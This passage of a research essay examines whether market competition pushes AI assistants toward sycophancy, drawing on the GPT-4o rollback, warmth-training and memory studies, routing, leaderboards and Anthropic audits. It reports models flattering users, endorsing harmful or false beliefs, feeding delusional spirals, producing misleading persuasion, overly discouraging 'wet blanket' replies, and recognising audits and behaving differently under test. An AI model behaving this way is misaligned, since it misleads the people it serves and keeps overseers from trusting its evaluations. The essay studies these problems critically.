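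The difference arises because this user keeps only the answer they like, while the person who picks a model accepts whatever it then says. No model has to become more flattering for this to happen. Repeated answers aren't independent, and a model usually gives the same answer each time to a factual question it has learned well. If the chance of a wrong endorsement were 2%, five attempts would produce at least one only about 10% of the time. Asking repeatedly therefore works best on questions where a model's answers vary, such as who was at fault in an argument. Favorable ratings were easier to shop for on complex bonds for the same reason.

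Pushing back may work better than asking again, because the user's objection stays in the conversation and can influence the next answer, as it did in Naveed and Fain's tests. A careful user would still take the earlier answers into account, but someone who thinks they have corrected a mistake probably won't.

A user can ask once in settings for encouragement or criticism and get it in every later conversation. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that memory can make a model more agreeable even without such a request, through a stored profile of the user.

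Memory also makes an assistant harder to leave. Wu found that 62.7% of the #keep4o posts that gave personalised support or a shared history as a reason for keeping the model also mentioned trust or a relationship. Long-term memory was the second most common feature request in the survey by Awan and colleagues. If memory makes an assistant both more agreeable and harder to replace, users may stay for reasons unrelated to flattery and still receive more of it.

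The controls for choosing a model don't always work as users expect. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), which studies Reddit posts about new models, paraphrases one user who was relieved to find the older models in ChatGPT's settings and another who complained that the product ignored their choice of model.

### Which messages come before longer conversations

Companies can see how long people keep talking, so it matters whether flattery prolongs conversations. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) examined 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots. All the logs showed signs of delusional thinking. Among messages where the researchers could identify the model, most involved GPT-4o.

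The team defined 28 kinds of message, such as a user expressing suicidal thoughts or a chatbot claiming to be sentient, and had a language model label every message. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages showed some form of sycophancy. For each kind of message, the researchers then fitted this regression:

log(messages remaining) = β₀ + β₁ × (1 if the message is of this kind, otherwise 0) + β₂ × (fraction of the conversation already completed) + error

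e^β₁ is the ratio of the expected remaining conversation length after a message of this kind to the expected remaining length after other messages at the same relative point. The ratio was more than two when either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest. Conversations also tended to last longer after the chatbot claimed to be sentient, exaggerated its abilities or attributed great importance to the user or their ideas. The researchers classified only the last of these as sycophancy.

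The regression can't show whether such messages prolong conversations. Suppose romantic messages appear only in conversations with devoted users, who would have talked for a long time anyway. A message halfway through a 1,000-message conversation has 500 messages after it, compared with 5 in a 10-message conversation. The regression would link romantic messages to much longer remaining conversations even if they had no effect. Moore and colleagues say their results are correlational and call for research on causes.

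The model's labels also varied in reliability. In a sample checked by human raters, a majority agreed with the model on 11 of the 12 messages it had labelled as romantic interest from the chatbot, but on only 4 of the 13 it had labelled as attributing great importance to the user or their ideas. The result most relevant to flattery therefore depends on the less reliable label.

Ordinary users may behave quite differently. The researchers had no comparison group of people unharmed by chatbots, and one participant supplied 31% of all the messages. Even in this group, the median conversation was 14 messages long. A longer conversation also doesn't show that a user will return next month, and in Naveed and Fain's experiments, conversation length didn't track how much people liked the assistant.

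The parts of the chat logs that Moore and colleagues left out might show how often people ask again after an answer they don't like, and whether they stop once the chatbot agrees. ChatGPT stores a conversation as a tree, which gains a new branch whenever the user asks for another answer or edits an earlier message. To make the logs readable, the researchers followed a single branch through each conversation. A developer could study the other branches across all its users without surveying them.

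### Users who notice flattery

Flattery also drives some people away. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, studied 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the ChatGPT forum on Reddit between July and December 2025. Some users had caught ChatGPT's flattery by showing it business ideas they knew were bad, or by giving the same prompt to Claude or Gemini. Using several assistants can therefore help people detect flattery as well as seek it out.

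Most of the responses the researchers describe involved staying with ChatGPT. About 8% of the discussions concerned custom prompts or instructions for reducing flattery. One user advised asking neutral questions, explaining that someone who says they felt unwell after eating a banana and had read about allergies will get an answer about allergies, while someone who asks about the benefits and drawbacks of bananas will get a more balanced one. Others skipped the compliments and read the rest.

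Some users did leave assistants that flattered them. One switched to Grok and was pleased when it called an offensive joke rude. Another stopped using AI for companionship or advice. Flattery can therefore lead users to stop having personal conversations with a company's assistant, even if they keep using it for other things.

Others valued the validation, particularly people dealing with trauma, isolation or poor mental health. The researchers estimate that about 10% of the discussions were positive about sycophancy or related behaviour, and slightly fewer expressed serious concerns. They found the discussions by searching for words related to flattery and estimated the shares by matching lists of words, so the figures are weak evidence about users in general. The sample also leaves out people who never noticed the flattery and so have no reason to leave because of it.

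Buyers who can check answers, such as programmers and firms, are in a better position. Awan and colleagues cite a mid-2025 survey of 150 technical leaders by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic. It found that Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI in the business market and that most organisations used several models. In Awan and colleagues' own survey, users gave Claude 4.00 out of 5 for technical tasks, the highest score for any assistant in any category.

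The five complaints about sycophancy in that survey were also about Claude. With so few, this could easily be chance, but people who chose an assistant for its code might plausibly put up with some flattery in conversation. Buyers who test for working code penalise flattery only where it makes the code worse, so a company could satisfy them and still flatter them when they ask whether their business plan is any good.

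## How can user choice change a model whose training rewards ignore users?

After a training reform, a developer can still learn what users like from who comes back, which settings people change and what they complain about. It can act on this information without changing the training reward.

Training is only one step in producing an assistant. A developer usually trains several versions and releases one of them. It also chooses the assistant's personality, writes the system prompt, may add notes about each user, and may send different questions to different models. Users' preferences can influence any of these choices, and they can also return through public rankings or the instructions that graders follow.

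| Route | What comes in from users | Who decides | What changes | Would a user-independent reward block it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release decisions | Ratings and return rates in A/B tests | The developer's managers | Which version people get | No, but it may leave less flattery to choose from |
| Personality | Complaints and requests about tone | The product team | The style the model learns | Not if the developer trains style separately |
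| Prompts and memory | Settings, past conversations, test results | The product team and the user | What the model reads before it answers | Only partly |
| Routing | Switching between models | An automatic router | Which model answers | No, because the router learns from its own signals |
| Leaderboards | Public votes | Voters, then the developer | Which version the developer publishes | Only if the developer would otherwise train on the votes |
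| Graders | Predictions of users' satisfaction | Whoever instructs the graders | The training reward | Yes, because such a reward isn't user-independent |

### Choosing which version to release

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 shows how a release decision can favour flattery. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how the company builds such an update. Staff test many small training changes separately, then combine them into one model and train it with several reward signals, including whether answers are correct and safe and whether users like them. The candidate then goes through automated tests, safety checks and trials by experienced staff, who judge how it feels to use. Finally, OpenAI runs an A/B test with a small number of users and compares their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between pairs of answers and how they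 use the product.

*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, *New York Times*, 2025) reconstructs the decision from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers made many versions of the update and tested on users the few that scored best for intelligence and safety. One version, which staff called HH, did best. Users preferred its answers and, according to four employees, were more likely to come back to it every day. But the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH did too much to keep conversations going and was too extravagant in its praise.

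OpenAI says some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but their main concern was its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. The automated tests generally looked good, but none of the tests OpenAI used for release decisions measured sycophancy. The company chose to rely on the good results from users rather than the impressions of a few testers.

OpenAI finished releasing HH on 25 April. Users soon complained that ChatGPT was telling them they were geniuses. When one asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, it replied that the idea had potential. Two days after the release, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and the next day it began restoring an earlier version of the model.

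This isn't a clean example of market-level selection, because the update also trained the model on users' approval by adding a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and the other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. By removing the ratings signal, a training reform might have kept HH from becoming so flattering, but it wouldn't have changed how OpenAI chose among the candidates.

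It's also uncertain whether the testers liked HH because it flattered them. The update also changed memory and added more recent data, and the experiments on policy questions and economic decisions found that people gained little from flattery beyond the default level. An A/B test compares whole versions, so a version that is better at coding and slightly more flattering may win because of the coding. OpenAI was also choosing between whole versions when it rolled back the update. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, it returned to a March version that Altman also seemed to consider too sycophantic, because it didn't want to lose that version's improvements in maths, science and coding.

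A/B tests can detect very small preferences because companies can run them on so many users. Suppose 500,000 people try each of two versions and about half of them return the next day. The margin of error on the difference in return rates is about 0.2 percentage points. It was about 1.5 points when Conlon and Schwardmann measured whether people wanted the same chatbot again. An effect too small for academics to detect could therefore decide which version a company releases. And because the test doesn't show why people came back, the company might not know that it had selected for flattery.

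This kind of selection can also happen often. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, whereas the earlier drift model assumed a new generation every six months. But versions from the same honest training process would probably differ less than rival companies' models do, so each choice would have a smaller effect.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first explanation of the episode, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. This may not be enough, since people in the three-week experiment didn't tire of a flattering assistant. In its second explanation, OpenAI committed to blocking releases over problems with a model's behaviour even when the A/B tests look good. That would address the release decision, as long as staff can recognise the problem and managers accept their judgement.

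### Choosing a personality

After complaints that GPT-5 was cold, OpenAI gave its successor, GPT-5.1 Instant, a warmer tone. A developer can make a model warmer without ratings by training it to imitate replies written in a warm tone. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether such training makes models less accurate or more willing to endorse users' mistakes.

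Researchers took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the replies to sound warmer while keeping their meaning and facts. They then trained GPT-4o and four smaller models with downloadable weights on the rewritten replies. Before and after the training, they asked the models trivia and medical questions and tested whether the models would repeat common misconceptions or promote conspiracy theories.

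The original models were wrong between 4% and 35% of the time, depending on the test. Warmth training raised the error rate by 7.4 percentage points on average. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad, and to 11 points when the user suggested a wrong answer, such as London for the capital of France. The warm models were about 40% more likely to affirm a user's incorrect belief.

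Any further training might have damaged the models, so the researchers also trained three of them on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold, direct style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 13 points lower than the originals' to 3 points higher. Warmth therefore seems to be the cause, although the two styles may have differed in other ways. The warm models also gave shorter answers, but adjusting for length barely reduced the effect.

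The warm models mostly did as well as the originals on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematical reasoning, so a developer that ran only those tests would have missed the problem. Commercial developers use more elaborate training and may be able to avoid the trade-off. But the experiment mainly tested questions with definite answers. Ibrahim and colleagues found early evidence that warm models also affirm users too readily when giving personal advice, where many people want warmth.

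A developer could accidentally make an assistant more flattering while responding to requests for a friendlier one. A reward that ignores users wouldn't prevent this if the developer trained for warmth in a separate step, because the model would learn in that step by imitating examples, not from rewards. Rewarding warmth and accuracy together might work, but the researchers say it is an open question whether models can keep both.

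Newer models may manage the trade-off between warmth and accuracy better. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* reported that the updated model gave responses containing a factual error 68% less often than GPT-5.5 Instant on financial, medical and legal prompts. OpenAI also said the model would correct users when agreeing with them "wouldn't be useful". But OpenAI didn't measure warmth in that comparison, so the result doesn't show whether the trade-off has gone away.

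### System prompts, memory and user profiles

Changing the system prompt is much faster than retraining, and it was OpenAI's first remedy in April 2025. In January 2026 the company changed the system prompt of GPT-5.2 Instant to make its default personality more conversational, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*. Ibrahim and colleagues also instructed three models to be warm instead of training them to be. The loss of accuracy was smaller and less consistent than with training, but it reached 14 percentage points for one model and 12 for another when users expressed incorrect beliefs.

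User preferences already change other settings in this way. In January 2026 OpenAI reduced GPT-5.2's thinking time at two settings because it had observed that users preferred faster responses. It made another small cut in February after further tests. These changes had nothing to do with flattery, but a company could use the same kind of experiment to choose a model's instructions about tone. Training rewards that ignore users would not prevent this, because the company would be adjusting a finished model.

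Personalisation gives each user a different version of the assistant. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' experiment, adding a short profile of the user raised inappropriate agreement in all 14 models. The increase was 0.3 percentage points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the extra text alone doesn't explain the result.

Past conversations had a smaller effect. Adding a long conversation that revealed someone's personal circumstances raised inappropriate agreement by 1.7 to 2.6 points, even when the conversation was with a different person. A conversation of the same length about maths and science lowered it by about 1.5 points. When that technical conversation came between the profile and the question, the total increase was 2.4 points, compared with 7 when the profile came directly before the question. So a product's designers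 could make an assistant more or less flattering by choosing where to put the information it remembers.

The way users write can also bring out flattery. Without any profile, the models agreed inappropriately 34% of the time when the user seemed unwilling to hear disagreement, and 14% when the user seemed open to it. Someone who wants reassurance may get it without changing any settings.

The researchers used invented users and questions written to invite agreement, so these figures don't show how often memory causes flattery in ordinary use. OpenAI said in its account of the GPT-4o update that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that the company had no evidence of a broad increase.

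It's hard to say how much a training reform would reduce flattery caused by personalisation. If the training questions never include a user profile, the reward can't correct how a model responds to one. But the large differences between models suggest that personalisation need not cause much flattery. Companies are adding more personalisation. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) reported in May that GPT-5.5 Instant, then the new default model, was more personalised, and said this could increase people's reliance on ChatGPT.

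### Routing between models

When OpenAI launched GPT-5, ChatGPT used a router, a program that chooses which of several models answers each question. According to the GPT-5 system card, a document about the model's design and safety, the router learned continuously from signals including when users switched models, which responses they preferred and whether the answers were correct. Fortune (2025) reported that some critics blamed the router for GPT-5's poor early reception.

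A router like this could increase flattery even if none of the models changed. Suppose one model endorses users' mistaken claims 20% of the time and another 40%. If the router sends 30% of questions to the second model, the overall endorsement rate is 26%. Now suppose people often switch models after a frank answer, and the router learns to send similar questions to the more agreeable model. If that model's share rises to 60%, the overall rate rises to 32%.

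Training each model on rewards that ignore users wouldn't stop this, because the router has its own training signals. The signal for correct answers would counteract this on factual questions, but it would be less useful for advice about a quarrel. The example assumes people switch models because they want agreement, but they may only want a faster answer or a more capable model.

ChatGPT no longer works this way for most consumers. In December 2025 OpenAI stopped switching models automatically for people on the free plan and the low-cost Go plan, saying it wanted to give them more choice. In the GPT-5.5 period, users with access to the setting could turn automatic switching on or off. Since August 2026, Plus and Pro subscribers have used the same model for both quick and longer answers, and they choose how much it thinks. By late October, automatic extra thinking was a setting in ChatGPT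 Business, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*.

Routing can also reduce flattery. A company could send people who want reassurance to its most candid model, much as ChatGPT moved sensitive conversations away from GPT-4o. The effect depends on what the company trains the router to do.

### Public leaderboards

Chatbot Arena ranks models by the public's votes between pairs of answers. A high rank is good publicity, so developers have a reason to care what voters like.

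Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded 12,759 Chatbot Arena examples in which users had made a claim. Voters preferred the more agreeable answer in 28.4% of cases and the less agreeable one in 19.8%. In the rest, the two answers were equally agreeable. If only agreeableness affected votes and the equal cases split evenly, a model that was more agreeable than its rival whenever they differed would win about 54% of votes. That is a lead of about 30 points on the Elo scale from chess, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning.

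The advantage from flattery could be much smaller, because many questions contain no claim to agree with, and when they do, agreeing is often right. However, voters preferred agreeable answers more strongly when more was at stake for the user. The gap between the two percentages was 7.8 points for low-stakes claims and 16.3 for high-stakes ones. In Anthropic's dataset, where paid workers chose the more helpful answer, the gap fell from 12.5 points to 2.9 as the stakes rose, so people do not always favor agreement more when the stakes are higher.

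Training a model on the votes is ordinary preference-based training, which a training reform would rule out. But the reform wouldn't stop a developer from entering several versions of a model and publicising the one that ranked highest. This would resemble rating shopping. Like a bond rating, the ranking would influence people who had never seen the alternatives.

### Graders who predict satisfaction

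Replacing users' ratings with the judgements of paid raters or an AI model still leaves the reward dependent on users if those graders predict how satisfied the user would be.

A reward can favour agreement even if the grading instructions don't mention satisfaction. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' experiment with AI graders, supportiveness raised inappropriate agreement more than any other value. Its grading instructions rewarded answers that "validate their views", and the resulting model agreed inappropriately about 6 percentage points more often than one trained under the opposite instructions.

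In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to win over a simulated audience. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign messages for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. GPT-4o mini played 20 audience members with different biographies, who each compared two messages and chose the one they preferred. The researchers then trained the models on the messages that most of the audience chose. In a second version, the models also learned to predict the audience's reasons.

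The researchers compared each trained model with its original version, using GPT-4o to count messages that misrepresented a product or contained disinformation. GPT-4o's labels matched those of human checkers in 88 of 100 sampled cases.

| Task | Model | Share of contests won against the untrained model | Misleading messages before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% to 1.3% |
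| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% to 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% to 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% to 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% to 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% to 5.5% |

Misleading messages became more common in five of the six cases, although the researchers had instructed the models to stay truthful. One trained model wrote that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description didn't mention. But the increases in the sales task were small, at three or four more misleading pitches per thousand. Success and dishonesty also didn't always go together. The Qwen model misled customers more often without selling noticeably more, and the Llama model became more successful on social media while spreading less disinformation. The paper's abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales from one version of the training with a 14% rise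 in deceptive marketing from the other, which makes the sales result look neater than it was.

The simulated customers predicted real people's choices well in the one case the researchers checked. In 925 comparisons, people preferred the trained Llama model's product description to the untrained model's 56.2% of the time, almost the same as in the simulation. However, this test measured only how appealing the descriptions were. People didn't receive the products, so they couldn't penalise false claims, as El and Zou acknowledge real users might.

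The harmful side effects depended more on the audience. When the researchers described the simulated people by characteristics such as age and income instead of giving them biographies, the trained models still won more contests. On average, misrepresentation in sales rose by 18% and disinformation in elections didn't change, while posts encouraging harmful behaviour became slightly less common. A developer that used simulated users could therefore get different results depending on how it described them.

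The experiment is only indirect evidence about flattery, because these models were trying to persuade an audience, not agreeing with a user who had asked for advice. It does show that a model can become less honest without any real person rating its answers, since simulated customers made the choices in place of real ones.

### What the business rewards

Companies decide how to use all of these routes, so their incentives matter. One reassuring argument is that a company that relies on subscriptions has no direct reason to make people talk for longer. Someone who pays $20 a month brings in the same revenue whether they talk to the assistant for ten minutes or ten hours, and longer conversations cost the company more in computing.

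A company that sells subscriptions has a reason to keep its users subscribed. A customer who pays $20 a month and has a 5% chance of cancelling each month pays for 20 months on average, or $400. If a more agreeable assistant reduced that chance to 4.5%, the average would rise to about $444. The company therefore earns more from flattery if it makes people stay, even if it doesn't change how long they talk. Useful answers can also make people stay, and flattery may cause some subscribers to leave.

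Growth can matter as much as revenue. OpenAI needs billions of dollars from investors, and the number of people who use ChatGPT helps justify its valuation. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that in early 2023 OpenAI hired a firm to track how often people used ChatGPT, which was controversial inside the company at the time. By April 2025, the share of people who returned each day or week had become an important measure for the company.

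In October 2025, according to four employees, Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all staff. He warned of "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and said the newer, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

The memo described users' feelings about a less validating model as a competitive problem. It isn't evidence that OpenAI decided to make ChatGPT more flattering, since a company could reach such a target by adding features or making its product faster. That month, Altman wrote that OpenAI had reduced the serious mental health risks, and the company was already preparing to make ChatGPT friendlier again.

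OpenAI describes its aim as "healthy engagement". Its spokesperson, Hannah Wong, told the newspaper that the company builds ChatGPT to help people thrive and reach their goals, and that it looks at whether they return, because returning shows that the product is useful. Return visits are a reasonable measure for many purposes, but people may also return because they enjoy being told they are right. In an earlier study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't show that heavy use caused these outcomes, since lonely people may use ChatGPT more.

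Companies also have reasons to avoid flattery. The April 2025 update embarrassed OpenAI, and by November the company faced five lawsuits over users' deaths. Its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, discourages sycophancy. An August 2026 revision also clarified how assistants should respond to false or unsupported premises, according to the company's *Model Release Notes*.

Advertising weakens the argument about subscriptions, because a longer conversation can show more adverts. On 9 February 2026, OpenAI began testing adverts in the US for adults on the free and Go plans. OpenAI said that it generates ChatGPT's answers independently of advertising and optimises them for what is most helpful to the user. It also said that subscribers on the more expensive plans would see no adverts, and that during the test none would appear in conversations about sensitive subjects such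 as health, mental health or politics.

The statement addresses the worry that advertisers will influence the answers, but not whether time spent in the app affects which version of the assistant OpenAI releases. The restriction on sensitive subjects keeps adverts out of some of the conversations where flattery could do the most harm, although it may not cover conversations about an ordinary quarrel between friends. In August 2026 OpenAI also announced unlimited text chats for people on the free and Go plans, the plans on which it had tested adverts.

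## Have commercial assistants become more flattering under competition?

If people reward flattery and developers respond, newer assistants should agree with their users more than older ones did. A comparison of 54 models from eight companies found no clear sign of this since 2024, although it could have missed a slow drift. Anthropic's tests of its own models mostly show flattery falling.

### The same 60 messages to 54 models

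Conlon and Schwardmann tested whether the chatbots in their decision experiment were typical of the market. Each of the experiment's 30 decisions had two opening messages, one from a user leaning each way. In one pair, the user is deciding how many paid counting jobs to take on and leans towards either more or fewer. The researchers sent all 60 messages to 54 other models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, DeepSeek, Mistral, Alibaba and xAI. Claude Sonnet 4 then counted how many points in each reply supported the user's leaning and how many opposed it.

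A neutral score is 50%, because an adviser that gave the same pros and cons to users on opposite sides would support one as much as it opposed the other. Every model scored above 50%, so they all adjusted their arguments to suit the user. About 65% of them did this less than the experiment's baseline chatbots, and none did it as much as the version instructed to be more flattering.

The first few models were moderately less sycophantic than later ones. Sycophancy has trended slightly upward since 2024, but the trend isn't statistically significant (p = 0.136). Separate ratings of how much the models flattered and agreed with the user showed no significant trend either.

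At the estimated rate, models would take 10.1 years to become as flattering as the version with the extra instruction. But the estimate is uncertain. The range implied by the p-value runs from a slight decline to a rise a little over twice as fast, which would bring models to that level in about four and a half years.

Market-level selection could be happening without showing up in this test. In the earlier worked example, where user choice slowly moves each generation of models towards a preferred level of agreement, average agreement rises by only about 3.5 points in two years, which would be hard to detect with a test like this. The result is stronger evidence against a faster route, in which a developer works out what level users like best and moves straight to it, unless most developers had already done so by 2024.

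The comparison also gives every model equal weight, no matter how many people use it. Users could be moving from franker models to more agreeable ones without changing the average.

### What the test leaves out

The researchers accessed the models through the companies' developer interfaces and told every model to have a friendly conversation and reply in about two sentences. Consumer apps have their own system prompts and may remember things about the user. Conlon and Schwardmann also collected replies from ChatGPT itself, and describe their baseline chatbot as similar in style. But the messages included no personal history, so the test can't show whether memory features have made the apps more flattering.

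The test also stops at the first reply, before the user has a chance to object. First replies are still informative, because in the main experiment the chatbots did less to move people away from their initial leanings on decisions where the chatbots' first replies were more supportive.

Claude Sonnet 4 found no points on either side in 24.4% of cases, and the researchers counted those replies as 50% supportive. This pulls scores towards 50%. A model that supports the user 70% of the time when it offers arguments would score about 65% if it offered none in a quarter of its replies. Differences between models, and any trend over time, could therefore look smaller than they are.

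The AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4, seems to have worked reasonably well. Four research assistants checked 160 conversations from the main experiment. Claude agreed with them 79% of the time about whether the chatbot had raised a particular point, and they agreed with each other 73% of the time. But Claude rated the baseline chatbots' agreement with the user at 7.5 out of 9 on average, compared with the research assistants' 5.8, so the comparisons between models are more reliable than the absolute levels. The research assistants also saw only conversations with two OpenAI models, so their checks don't show whether Claude judges Anthropic's models as strictly as other companies' models.

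### How much the models differ

Cheng and colleagues compared 11 models from seven companies with human judgements. Besides the 2,000 Reddit disputes described earlier, they used two larger sets of cases. One contained 3,027 requests for advice. Newspaper columnists and popular Reddit commenters endorsed the person's actions 39% of the time, and the models did so 47% more on average. The other contained 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, such as deceiving someone, and the models endorsed these actions 47% of the time on average.

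The last figure covers only replies that explicitly approved or disapproved of the action, which makes it less alarming. The typical model gave 1,432 such replies to the 6,560 statements, so it explicitly approved in about one in ten of all its replies. Other replies may have approved implicitly, such as by offering tips without questioning the plan. The researchers got similar results when they also counted implicit approval.

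This audit covers models available in 2025, so it can't show a trend. It found that models from all the major developers were more approving than people on average, so users have less choice than they would if some companies sold flattering assistants and others sold frank ones.

Other tests, including Bhattacharjee and colleagues' comparison of 14 models, have found large differences between models. That comparison included small models such as GPT-4o Mini, so the leading assistants available at any one time probably differ less.

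Rozado's *The Age of AI Flattery* also reports that flattery varies widely between models. In an informal experiment, Rozado simulated 2,400 conversations about everyday topics such as travel, relationships and writing. A simulated user challenged each assistant's first answer, and GPT-4.1 mini judged whether the next reply contained hints of flattery. Some models flattered the user in around 10% of replies and others in more than half. When the simulated user made implausible claims, such as that 5G can control minds, models still offered some validation in 3% to 20% of replies, depending on the model.

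Rozado found that newer models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 tended to flatter more often than GPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Conlon and Schwardmann found a flat trend, but they mainly counted arguments in the first reply, while Rozado counted praise after the user objected, such as calling the objection insightful. Models may have become more effusive with users who push back without becoming more one-sided at the start. Rozado's post is weaker evidence about the trend because it gives no figures for individual models.

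### Anthropic's record with Claude

Anthropic has published several measurements of flattery in Claude. *Anthropic sycophancy reduction metrics for Claude 4.5 model family* (2026), a third-party summary, reports that the three Claude 4.5 models scored 70 to 85% lower than Claude Opus 4.1 on measures of sycophancy and of encouraging users' delusions. In November 2025, the 4.5 models were less sycophantic than all the other leading models Anthropic tested with Petri, its freely available auditing tool.

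Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model, describes an audit with about 4,100 test sessions for each. An investigator model sets up a scenario and can play the user, and a judge model then scores the transcript on several dozen traits. The judge scores traits even when the scenario gives the model little chance to show them, so the scores depend on the mix of scenarios. Anthropic says they are useful mainly for comparing models. An 80% drop in a flattery score therefore doesn't mean that users encounter 80% less flattery.

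Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) comes closer to what users experience. In a random sample of a million conversations with Claude, the company found that roughly 6% were requests for personal guidance. An automatic classifier checked whether Claude pushed back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas only as much as they deserved and spoke frankly. The classifier found sycophancy in 9% of the guidance conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality (quoted in Willison, 2026).

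The 9% figure is much lower than the 51% that Cheng and colleagues found on Reddit disputes, but the two aren't comparable. They chose disputes in which the user was in the wrong, while many people who ask Claude for guidance may have a sensible plan.

Anthropic also gave newer models real conversations in which earlier versions of Claude had flattered the user, and graded the newer models' replies. This is a demanding test because the flattering answers appear to be the model's own, and it has to change course. Anthropic found significantly less sycophancy from Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview, overall and in advice about relationships.

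Reducing flattery can have side effects. Anthropic described sycophancy as "markedly improved" in Claude Sonnet 5 compared with Sonnet 4.6, but found slightly more "wet blanket" replies, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising. Users might well dislike these, since Naveed and Fain's participants rated an objective assistant lower.

A less flattering model is not necessarily more honest in other respects. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 less honest under pressure than recent Claude models. It was more willing to follow a system prompt that told it to assert something it knew to be false, if the falsehood seemed fairly harmless. A business might find it easier to make a product built on such a model flatter its customers.

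Audit results are also becoming harder to interpret because models increasingly recognise tests. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic examined the model's internal workings and found signs in 43% of audit transcripts that it had treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. According to cheema, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this changes the model's behaviour. A model that corrects users more readily when it suspects a test would flatter people more in ordinary use than its audit score suggests, though a model could also flatter more when it suspects a test.

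### Which results can be compared across companies

A comparison between companies needs the same questions and the same judge for every model.

| Measure | Models | Comparable across companies? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conlon and Schwardmann's 60 messages | 54 models from eight companies | Yes | First replies only |
| Cheng and colleagues' audit | 11 models from seven companies | Yes | Covers only models available in 2025 |
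| Bhattacharjee and colleagues' test | 14 models | Yes | Invented users and questions |
| Rozado's simulated conversations | Models from several companies | Roughly | Informal, with no figures for each model |
| Petri | Any model | Yes, with the same settings | Anthropic ran the 2025 comparison itself |
| Anthropic's system card audits | Mainly Claude | Only if rivals go through the same audit | Scores depend on the scenarios |
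| Anthropic's guidance study | Claude | No | Other assistants' users may ask different things |

Simula, a Norwegian research institute, notes in its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that some of Anthropic's headline results depend on in-house tests or on settings that outsiders can't use. This is common in the industry. Simula also says the card gives more information about comparisons between models than the OpenAI and Google system cards Simula reviewed.

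In-house scores for Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 therefore can't be compared unless the companies used the same test. Conlon and Schwardmann published the table's largest cross-company comparison in May 2026, before these three became the leading assistants, so the flat trend doesn't cover them.

### Three explanations for the flat trend

Developers may already offer about as much flattery as users want, which is how Conlon and Schwardmann interpret their results. Or they may be withholding flattery that would win them users, because they fear bad publicity or lawsuits or think it is wrong. It may also be that users don't choose assistants by how much they flatter, in which case the amount of flattery depends on how developers happen to train their models.

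A change in one assistant's behaviour would affect its number of users differently under each explanation.

| Explanation | If the assistant became more flattering | If it became franker |
|---|---|---|
| Developers already match what users want | It would lose users | It would lose users |
| Developers are holding back | It would gain users | It would lose users |
| Users don't choose on flattery | Little would change | Little would change |

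The experiments on what people like fit the first row best, but they measured ratings and stated choices. If people keep using the assistant they are used to, or pick the one that writes the best code, the third explanation could still be right.

The explanations also imply different things for the next few years. If developers already match what users want, average flattery should stay at its current level, and a company that reduced it would face pressure to restore it.

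If developers are holding back on flattery, the trend could change suddenly. Flattery could rise if a rival gained users through it or a company ran short of money. New lawsuits or another public embarrassment would discourage it, much as legal penalties made corporate bond ratings more cautious.

If flattery doesn't affect which assistant users choose, it should rise or fall with changes in training methods and have little effect on market share. A training reform would then last, because no commercial pressure would work against it.

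Anthropic cut its sycophancy scores by 70 to 85%, which doesn't fit the simplest version of the first explanation well, because a company already giving users what they wanted should be reluctant to make such a change. Anthropic may have accepted losing some users on principle, or found that its users didn't mind. It also sells a lot to businesses, which may want less flattery than people who use a chatbot for companionship. These possibilities are hard to tell apart without figures on how many users came or left after each change.

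Companies competing for the same users should converge on the level of flattery those users prefer, yet the rate of inappropriate agreement has ranged from almost zero in some models to nearly half of cases in others. Users may not care much about flattery, companies may differ in how far they restrain it, or the models may serve different people.

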